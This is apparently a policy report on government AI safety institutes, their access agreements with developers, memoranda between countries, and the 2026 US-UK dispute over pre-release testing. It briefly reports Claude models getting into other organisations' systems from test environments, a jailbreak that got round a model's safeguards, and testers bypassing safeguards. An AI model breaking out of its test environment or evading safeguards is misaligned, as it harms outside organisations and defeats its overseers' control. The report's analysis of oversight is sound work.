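Others have reached more favourable conclusions about GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Two weeks before CAISI finished, Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found the model on par with leading American models at investigating security problems and discovering vulnerabilities. The companies and CAISI may both be right, because finding a flaw is a different task from building a working attack on it.

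CAISI's method has weaknesses too. A single figure for months behind the frontier averages near-equality in mathematics with a wide gap in hacking, and a government worried about cyberattacks cares mostly about the hacking. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the hacking puzzles from only some of the tasks. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, because CAISI keeps it secret to stop developers from training on it. The institute is also awkwardly placed to judge Chinese models, because its mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, went beyond safety to cover cost, adoption and censorship. Choosing the benchmarks in advance partly addresses the concern about impartiality, but independent repetition of the tests would do more.

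Still, testing without permission has large advantages. DeepSeek and Z.ai could not refuse, choose which version CAISI saw or ask it to withhold an embarrassing result. CAISI ran both models on servers it controlled, so the developers could not see its questions. The disadvantage is that CAISI could test GLM-5.2 only after its release.

CAISI presumably needed the companies' help to test the American models in the comparison, because it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards that come with their public versions. If the companies stopped helping, the institute could still test Chinese models but would find it harder to say how far behind they were. The comparison also gave the public some information about American models despite the White House's instruction to stop publishing assessments. An assessment of another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, came after the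 model's release in August.

### The British agreements

The British institute also depends on the companies' consent, and a company can have agreements with both institutes. Microsoft announced agreements with both at once in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Both cover tests of its frontier models and their safeguards, to reduce risks to national security and large-scale risks to public safety. Microsoft and the American government's scientists will also develop shared datasets and procedures for testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). If the British institute used them too, the two governments could compare results more easily.

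The British institute has more staff to use its access, but the US government can interrupt that access, as it did for 17 days in September 2026.

### Whether voluntary access is enough

The main argument for voluntary access is that the institute has obtained so much without any legal power. Five competing companies signed agreements, and some let it test unreleased models. Developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards, which they might resist more if a regulator demanded these models and could use the results against the companies. Anthropic renegotiated and kept its agreement despite bad relations with the rest of the government. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump wanted agencies to phase out its products.

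The White House extended this approach on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each developer should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord morally binding and argued that the companies have good reason to police themselves and one another because their own future is at stake.

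Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, disagreed. He asked Congress to require testing, evaluation and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026), and pointed out that the companies themselves warn that the technology is developing faster than its safeguards. It is also unclear whether the accord helps the institute, because a company might be able to meet the requirement for an outside evaluator by hiring a private one.

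A company can limit a test without leaving its agreement. It could provide the model a few days before release instead of a few weeks, leave some safeguards on, or withhold software tools that its customers will later have. The institute might not notice, and it would have little leverage if it did. If it complained publicly, it could lose access to the next model.

A test just before public release also comes too late to prevent accidents during a company's own testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The institute has examined some unreleased models, but it is not publicly known whether any company must offer it models that the company uses only internally.

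The number of evaluations is good evidence that the companies are willing to take part, but much weaker evidence that they give enough access, because outsiders cannot see how long the testers had or what a company held back. The government has been reluctant to release such information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in autumn 2026 the government declined to produce key documents about the separate testing scheme under the June order, despite an agreement it had made after a nonprofit sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

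Congress could require companies to give the institute access but leave decisions about products, including whether to release them, to the companies. A more modest step would be to publish the terms of the existing agreements, with any sensitive details removed. This would probably need no new law.

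## Memoranda of understanding between institutes

An access agreement gives an institute access to a company's models. Institutes usually work with foreign counterparts under a memorandum of understanding (MoU) between the two governments or the two institutes. The American institute's most specific MoU is its April 2024 memorandum with Britain. The later American texts cover more subjects but contain less about testing.

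### What an MoU is

An MoU between governments records in writing what they intend to do together, in wording that creates no obligations under international law. A written agreement between states is a treaty if they meant it to be binding, whatever its title, so drafters of MoUs show that they don't mean this by writing "participants" instead of "parties", "intend to" instead of "shall", and "becomes operative" instead of "enters into force". The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, a technology deal signed with Britain in September 2025, contains all three phrases and an explicit statement that it creates no legally binding obligations.

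American law uses "treaty" more narrowly, for an agreement the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Most of the country's binding international agreements are executive agreements, which the president makes without that vote, often under authority from a statute. Other countries can hold the United States to an executive agreement just as they can to a treaty. The United States has formal science and technology agreements with Japan and South Korea, and its 2025 technology deals with them do not replace those agreements. In *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025), Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, who used to work on such matters at the State Department, says the deals are not international agreements in the formal sense because they do not bind the countries that signed them, even though the White House calls them "bilateral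 agreements".

A joint statement is even less formal than a memorandum. Ministers announce a shared policy, and there may be nothing to sign. But the language can be firmer. In May 2024 Britain and Canada announced that they "will put measures in place" for staff secondments, while under the US-UK memorandum of the previous month the institutes would only "explore" exchanges. In the announcement, which Canada published as *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence safety*, the two governments also promised to work toward an MoU, so they evidently regarded a memorandum as the next step up.

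Unlike a memorandum of understanding, a research contract is enforceable in court. The American institute has one with OpenMined, a collaborative research and development agreement. Such contracts typically settle who supplies staff and equipment and who owns the results. The British and Japanese technology deals, by contrast, expressly exclude any commitment to spend money.

### What "not legally binding" leaves in place

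Even a non-binding memorandum is useful to staff. An official who wants to discuss an unreleased model's hacking ability with a foreign government needs to know whom to call, whether that person may receive the information and whether superiors approve of the conversation. A memorandum can settle some of these questions once, so that staff do not have to ask them again for every project.

The British technology deal provides for a ministerial working group within six months of taking effect and annual formal talks on progress. South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group for their own deal, as Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. In August, a Korean vice minister, Koo Hyuk-chae, discussed its progress in Washington with Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US agree to expand cooperation in nuclear, high-energy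 physics* (2026). These contacts are between ministries, so an institute's testers would still need their own.

Institutes also need a secure way to share sensitive findings. Britain and Canada plan to send some of theirs through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Those channels already connect people with security clearances, an arrangement that would take a new institute a long time to set up.

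Each side can also cite a signed text when the other departs from it. When the United States paused its technology deal with Britain in December 2025, Britain could say publicly that it looked forward to resuming the partnership. This leverage is weak, but a government that ignores its own signed intentions at least has to explain itself. The leverage also depends on outsiders being able to read the text, and governments often publish only a summary.

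Donovan expected any results from the 2025 deals to take time, perhaps years, because new projects might need a full proposal and review in each country. The State Department had also abolished its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation earlier that year. The office had negotiated and overseen thousands of international scientific agreements, and follow-up matters more when agreements are not legally enforceable.

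### The US-UK memorandum of April 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024, five months after their governments announced the two institutes. The UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), describes a plan for an "interoperable programme of work", meaning that each institute should be able to use the other's methods and results. Some of the provisions are much easier to check than others.

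The institutes first intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, technical infrastructure and procedures. They have done this at least in part. Two weeks after the signing, Donelan told Parliament in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches. They later ran tests together, which requires a common plan. In 2026 they separately reached similar conclusions about the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. That is encouraging, though two competent teams might have agreed without a memorandum.

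The memorandum's only numerical commitment was to "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model", and the institutes exceeded it. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, which is harder to arrange than testing a model that anyone can use. The memorandum only partly explains this result, because the tests also needed the companies' consent.

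A third provision covers technical safety research meant to advance scientific knowledge and align policy. It specifies no project or deadline, so almost any joint paper would satisfy it.

The institutes agreed to "explore" staff exchanges. The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, went further and listed "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the institutes would build shared capabilities. There is no public sign of a regular exchange programme. In September 2025 the two governments again said they intended to exchange talent, which suggests that they had not done much of it by then.

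Under the broadest provision, the institutes intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts. Contracts matter most because what an institute knows about an unreleased model usually comes from the model's developer. If OpenAI gave the American institute confidential details of a new model, the institute could pass them to the British institute only if its terms with OpenAI allowed it. Federal employees can also face criminal penalties for disclosing a company's trade secrets without authorisation. A company can therefore prevent much of the sharing that two governments have agreed on. A joint test avoids this problem when the company itself gives both institutes access. How much the institutes share outside such tests is not public.

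The two governments also promised to build similar partnerships with other countries and to work on international standards for safety testing. They kept the first promise within months, when the international network of institutes began work in November 2024. Standards take much longer, and the memorandum sets no date for judging progress on them.

Neither country has announced an end to the memorandum, although both governments that signed it have left office and both institutes have new names. The 2025 technology deal did not replace it, since under its terms the deal is not meant to affect existing agreements between the two countries. The institutes could therefore probably still rely on the memorandum when the Trump administration paused the deal.

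### The dialogue with the EU and the Technology Prosperity Deals

Four days after the British signing, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers from both sides, issued a joint statement announcing a dialogue between the American institute and the EU AI Office. The two were to exchange scientific information on subjects such as benchmarks, possible risks and technological trends, but the statement included no plan for joint tests or staff exchanges. The dialogue's present status is unclear, and the AI Office, as a regulator, is an awkward partner for the American institute under its current mandate.

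The Trump administration preferred to deal with countries one at a time. In Japan in October 2025, Kratsios, the White House science director, said, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and described bilateral agreements as the alternative. The administration signed three Technology Prosperity Deals that autumn, with Britain, Japan and South Korea. These memoranda cover a wide range of subjects, including quantum computing and nuclear fusion, and each has one item on the two countries' AI institutes.

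The British deal, signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, commits the institutes to "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models, improve "understanding of the most advanced model capabilities", and exchange talent. This part of the deal doesn't mention joint tests or the sharing of findings, which were the core of the 2024 memorandum. Understanding a model's capabilities could well involve both, but the wording doesn't require the institutes to continue either.

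Japan's version puts more emphasis on industry. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) calls for "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between the institutes and for improving their understanding of "both advanced AI models and sector-specific applications to drive continued AI adoption". This suits the Japanese institute, which focuses on methods and standards. The item does not mention staff exchanges.

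The Korean deal is similar. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), it refocuses the partnership with the Korean institute "on metrology and standards innovation". "Refocusing" implies a move away from an earlier emphasis, probably the one on safety. Better measurement would still help detect dangerous capabilities, so the change of purpose may matter less to the technical staff than to the officials who set their priorities.

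The Japanese and British deals have nearly the same exit terms. Either side can end the deal by written notice, which takes effect on an agreed date or, if none is agreed, after 180 days. The Japanese deal took effect when both sides had signed, but the British one takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. This condition soon caused problems.

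In December 2025 Kratsios announced that Britain would have to make "substantial progress" on trade before work on the technology deal could resume. According to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*, British rules on food and industrial goods frustrated American officials. The disagreements had nothing to do with AI testing. Because of the condition, the United States may never have needed to give the 180 days' notice. It could consider the deal not yet operative, in which case the six-month deadline for the working group had not started either.

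Talks resumed in February 2026 on civil nuclear power and fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. British officials were also talking to Kratsios about technology. But the parts of the deal on AI and quantum computing were not moving, according to the same Financial Times report as relayed by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in *СМИ* (2026). By late October the revival was still only partial. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reported that the two governments remained stuck on Britain's online safety rules and its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces.

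The institutes kept working in parallel during the pause, as their simultaneous agreements with Microsoft showed. But to Britain's disadvantage, the most recent text on the partnership had become a bargaining chip in a dispute about food and taxes. Japan and South Korea have avoided this so far. The Korean deal has at least produced a working group, though its public record does not show what the two institutes have done together.

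### Agreements without the United States

Britain and Canada announced their partnership on 20 May 2024, before Canada had opened its institute. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the British institute would share its priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers with the Canadian institute for joint research. The two countries had already signed an MoU on AI computing that January. They also planned to work with the American institute on "systemic AI safety", the protection of the systems in society that use AI.

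The UK and Canada renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, when Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, visited London. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work. The first is standards. The governments want compatible standards that would help each country recognise sound security practices, and will look for subjects where common international standards are possible. This could later make it easier for the two countries to accept each other's test results, though it falls well short of that.

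The second area is information sharing, including the use of Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. This is the most concrete addition, because a vague intention to share becomes more credible once the governments have agreed on a route. But the Five Eyes alliance includes the United States, and Britain and Canada may not be free to exchange everything they learn from American agencies or companies. The announcement also does not specify who decides whether a finding is sensitive enough for these channels.

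In the third area, technical cooperation, the institutes will regularly exchange information on what frontier models can do, new risks and test methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". These activities could be joint tests, or the institutes could just test different aspects of the same model and compare results.

The renewal is weaker than the original on staff secondments. In 2024 the two governments said they would put measures in place for secondments, and more than two years later they were "exploring" them. The announcement also does not repeat the offer of shared computing power or mention the MoU the governments had planned to work toward. These changes are not apparent from the headlines, which give the impression that the partnership deepened in every respect. There may be good reasons for the changes, such as the difficulty of sparing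 staff from small teams.

Australia has signed memoranda with Canada and Britain. The agreement with Canada, which the governments announced during a visit by the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, covers sharing information on risks, tools and evaluations, doing joint research, and supporting internationally recognised guidelines. The Australian Government's *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety* adds that the two countries had already worked together on the risks of AI-generated content. The agreement with Britain followed on 25 May 2026. The institutes aim to share expertise on new capabilities and testing, and to do joint research on measuring and managing risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security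 risks* (2026) adds that the agreement could lead to staff exchanges.

Australia was still setting up its institute when Britain signed an MoU with it. An MoU is probably most valuable to a new institute, which can use methods that took its partner years to develop. Britain gains less at first, though Australia may later share some of the work.

British ministers had wider reasons for such agreements. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from the British institute, which had just shown that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. But that test depended on access to an American model, and a memorandum with Canada or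 Australia cannot replace that access. The Canadian renewal came the month after the 17-day break in British access to new American models, though the two governments did not publicly connect the two.

### The agreements compared

The table covers the published texts, or summaries where governments have released only those. A dash means there is no term on the subject.

| Parties and instrument | Date | Testing | Information | Staff | Confidentiality | Exit |
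|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK memorandum | April 2024 | Shared approach; at least one joint test | Across all activities | Explore exchanges | Subject to laws, regulations and contracts | – |
| US-EU dialogue (joint statement) | April 2024 | – | Benchmarks, risks and trends | – | – | – |
| UK-Canada partnership (joint statement) | May 2024 | Share expertise to strengthen existing tests | Regular exchanges on standards | Measures for secondments | – | – |
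| US-UK technology deal | September 2025 | Best practices in measurement; understanding of advanced models | – | Exchange talent | – | Written notice; 180 days if no agreed date |
| US-Japan technology deal | October 2025 | Best practices in measurement; understanding of advanced models and applications | – | – | – | Written notice; 180 days if no agreed date |
| US-South Korea technology deal | October 2025 | Measurement and standards | – | – | – | – |
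| Australia-Canada memorandum | Around early 2026 | Support for common guidelines | Risks, methods, tools and evaluations | – | – | – |
| Australia-UK memorandum | May 2026 | Joint research on measurement and testing | Capabilities, risks and best practices | Possible exchanges | – | – |
| UK-Canada renewal | October 2026 | Explore coordinated evaluations | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods | Explore exchanges | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | – |

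The columns on confidentiality and exit have the most gaps. Some of the unpublished texts may well fill them, since officials would not normally exchange sensitive material without rules for handling it. But a company deciding whether to let an institute share its information cannot rely on rules it has not seen.

### What a new memorandum could add

Another memorandum like those of 2025 would add little to the relationship between the American and British institutes, which already know each other, have tested models together and have a broader memorandum from 2024. Even a vague memorandum can help an institute without established partners obtain training, methods and software. A memorandum cannot oblige a company to hand over a model or stop a president from restricting access to one, but it could address several problems that the existing texts leave unresolved.

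The most useful addition to a memorandum would be a commitment by each institute to ask companies, in every new access agreement, for permission to share its findings with the other institute. A company could refuse, or allow the institute to share its conclusions but not technical details. The 2024 memorandum makes an exception for contracts, so sharing currently depends on what each institute happened to negotiate. Settling permission in advance would save time when a finding is urgent.

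Memoranda need a separate clause for urgent warnings. None of the published terms includes a deadline for warning a partner about a dangerous capability. For example, an institute could agree to alert its partner within two or three days of finding that a model can break into hospital networks, through a named official and a secure channel. Britain and Canada already have such a channel, so adding a deadline would be a small step.

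The institutes also have secrets of their own to protect, such as the American institute's unpublished PortBench test. Sharing such a test would let a partner check the results independently, but it would also double the number of places from which the test could leak. A memorandum could specify who may hold the questions, where the partner may run the test, and what happens to the questions if the partnership ends.

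The existing exit terms cover ending a whole agreement, but an interruption is more likely. A government could promise to give notice and reasons before it suspends a partner's access, except in an emergency, and to set a date for reviewing the decision. Such a non-binding clause would not have prevented the pause of December 2025 or the break of September 2026, but it would have given Britain a specific promise to cite. For the same reason, a new text should be kept separate from trade negotiations, as the 2024 memorandum is.

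A memorandum could also include promises that outsiders can check, such as two joint tests a year or four secondments, and specify who pays the travelling staff and who arranges their security clearances. The 2024 memorandum supports this, since the institutes most clearly fulfilled the only provision with a number. But that is a single case, and officials may have put a number only on what they already expected to achieve.

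There is a reasonable case for keeping memoranda vague. A short, general text is easier to sign, and the 2024 memorandum might not have survived two changes of government if it had committed the institutes to a detailed programme that new ministers disliked. It would also be hard to persuade the present White House to accept precise terms for suspending access, because it wants to keep its freedom of action. The institutes could partly address these concerns by putting the details in annexes that their directors can revise. There is a precedent for this division. On the day of the British technology deal, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, signed a separate memorandum with a British department on carrying out the deal (NTIA, 2025).

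## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

Between June and October 2026 the US government twice moved to restrict the British institute's access to new American models. In June it barred all foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The 2024 memorandum between the two institutes did not prevent either step.

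That spring, Britain's access to American models had been better than any other foreign government's. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

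### The June export controls

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, only to vetted organisations. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute had tested both before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

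On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

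The government was worried about a jailbreak that Amazon had found for Fable 5. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had phoned the Treasury secretary about it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said publicly that the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gave a further reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, but named no source for it.

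The order applied to "any foreign national" and made no exception for the British institute's staff. The minister could tell the Lords only that Britain was in touch with the US government.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had added a filter against Amazon's technique, and CAISI had reviewed the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. In a letter summarised by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not comply.

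Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. The British institute could therefore use Fable 5 like any other customer. Whether the institute regained access to Mythos 5 is not public. It later published a report on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, but that work may have relied on earlier access.

### The "trusted partners" scheme

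The G7 leaders finished their summit at Evian in France five days after the controls began. They had discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China.

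There is no public sign that the scheme ever took effect for allied governments. Fortune (2026) reported that the phrase reappeared on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but these were American organisations. In August CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House calls participation voluntary, while CNBC's two anonymous sources said the government was dictating the choice. An ally that hoped for a general right of access at Evian would now apparently need Washington's approval for each model.

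The government had also begun to make requests before a model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing a single anonymous source, that in late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. One of the offices was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was reportedly also behind the September request. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

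### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and the British institute was not among them. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

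The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne (2026) had already complained on 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the institute took almost two months to answer the committee's request for a meeting. De Zoete wrote that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as adding that the institute could still test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps".

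This is a fair point about capabilities, because if two companies' best models are about equally good at hacking, testing one gives a reasonable idea of what attackers may soon be able to do with either. It is much less reassuring about safeguards, because each company builds its own, and testers learn little about the filters on Mythos 5.1 by testing Astra's.

Anthropic did not give the institute a reason for its decision, according to Bloomberg, but when it announced the model, it said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access. The June conditions may partly explain the decision. Anthropic had promised to cooperate on protocols for future models and could face new export controls if it failed to, so it had good reason to follow the government's wishes without a formal order.

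Politico reported the White House request on 24 September. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources only as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met Trump at the United Nations two days before the report and had spent the week promoting the British institute as a leader in AI safety.

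*White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration official told Politico that American review came first because the developers were American, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with the case of GPT-6 Astra, which the British institute had tested before release only a few weeks earlier. One explanation is that the policy concerned only the order of testing. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American review, and the British institute may have tested it second. Anthropic's American partners, however, were using Mythos 5.1 while the British institute was still waiting for it.

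### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's AI testing* (2026). The 17-day break that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so the real interruption could have been longer or shorter. For Mythos 5.1, it began by 1 September. No official has named an OpenAI model that the institute failed to get.

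Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said publicly the next day that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", The Indian Express reported. Gemini is a Google model, and Politico's report had concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan therefore confirmed that the institute was testing new American models, but not that it had regained the access it had reportedly lost. He also said that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies to "retain" access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. That wording is consistent with the position of British ministers, who never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1.

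Narayan credited conversations at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Neither government has published any terms. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and it is not publicly known whether the British institute has tested that model or Mythos 5.1.

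The table separates what people have said on the record from what depends on unnamed sources.

| Event in 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, 12–30 June | Anthropic's statements; Lutnick's public post on lifting them | Jassy's phone call |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI's objection to such a process | Which White House offices asked |
| Mythos 5.1 withheld, September | De Zoete's letter; Anthropic's announcement | British fears of protectionism |
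| Request to withhold new models, September | No official by name | Two sources for Politico, one British official for Bloomberg |
| Reversal, October | Narayan's statement that testing was under way | The change in American policy |

The September request very probably happened, since unnamed officials of both governments described it and neither government has denied it. Its exact wording and whether OpenAI acted on it are much less certain.

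### Whether American systems should come first

The White House wanted time to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners. This concern was serious because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to attackers until someone fixes those flaws, and each additional organisation with early access is another possible source of leaks. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in April, when it limited the first Mythos model to partners who could use it to protect critical software. By that reasoning, an ally's testing institute would seem to count as a defender.

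The risk from the British institute also seems small. The testers do not need the model's files, and a company can cut off their access at any time. The institute had worked with the first Mythos model since the spring, with no publicly known leak. Many American and British organisations run the same software, so if testers in London find a flaw and report it to the software's maker, any fix protects both countries.

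The American argument is much weaker once a model is on sale. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Withholding such models from British testers would only deny them early access and any special versions with weaker safeguards, since attackers could still use the public versions.

Britain replied publicly that AI risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had made a similar case at Evian, arguing that European use of the best models was also in America's interest, partly because the two financial systems are interconnected. Both statements are true, but they support sharing models eventually, and the White House could accept them and still insist on going first.

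A better argument for Britain is that outside testers find flaws that others miss. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Amazon still found a technique that alarmed the US government enough to shut the model down. More testers would not have guaranteed an earlier discovery, but the case does not support the view that one government's review is enough.

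The case also suggests that finding flaws is not enough. As one member of the House of Lords pointed out, the British institute had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay such releases. The minister maintained the government's position that existing regulators should handle this.

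An American head start is defensible only if it is short and time-limited. The 30-day limit in Trump's June order could have applied to Britain too, though 30 days is a long wait for an institute that published its findings on Mythos within a week of the announcement.

### What a memorandum would have had to say

AISI, the British institute, summarized the 2024 memorandum as an agreement to "share model access", among other things. The agreement could not protect AISI in 2026, because the American institute made neither decision. The September request reportedly came from a White House office that had not signed the memorandum. The June order came from the Commerce Department, whose secretary under a different president had signed the memorandum.

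A memorandum could have prevented the episode only if it included a promise from the US government as a whole. The government would have had to agree not to ask companies to withhold models from the British institute for longer than a fixed period, such as two weeks after US agencies received them. For cases like the June order, the Commerce Department would also have had to promise an export licence for named British testers. In return, Britain could have offered to test in secure facilities and to delay publication until the makers of vulnerable software had fixed it.

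Even then, Anthropic could have withheld Mythos 5.1 for reasons of its own, or because it guessed what the White House wanted.

The Biden administration might have signed such a text in 2024, when the promise would have looked easy to keep. But its lawyers would almost certainly have asked for a national security exception. The June order cited national security, and the September request would probably have qualified too, so a memorandum with that exception would have prevented very little. Probably no American government would sign without it. The Trump administration would be especially unlikely to, since its official justified the request by the companies' nationality, and Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

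Britain has a better chance of securing a promise of advance notice and an end date for each delay. The administration reportedly restored access in October after British lobbying, which suggests that it objects less to British testing than to giving up control over it. But Britain has no major AI developer and cannot offer early access to comparable models in exchange. Its main asset is the skill of its testers, and if it gave Washington a say over what they publish, other countries would have less reason to trust their results.

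Some members of parliament would prefer to rely on British law. In November a Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee proposed a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. Such a law could make testing a condition of doing business in Britain, giving companies a strong reason to cooperate. It would have been less useful for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not released outside the United States. A company facing an American export order also could not lawfully comply with a British demand for the same model.

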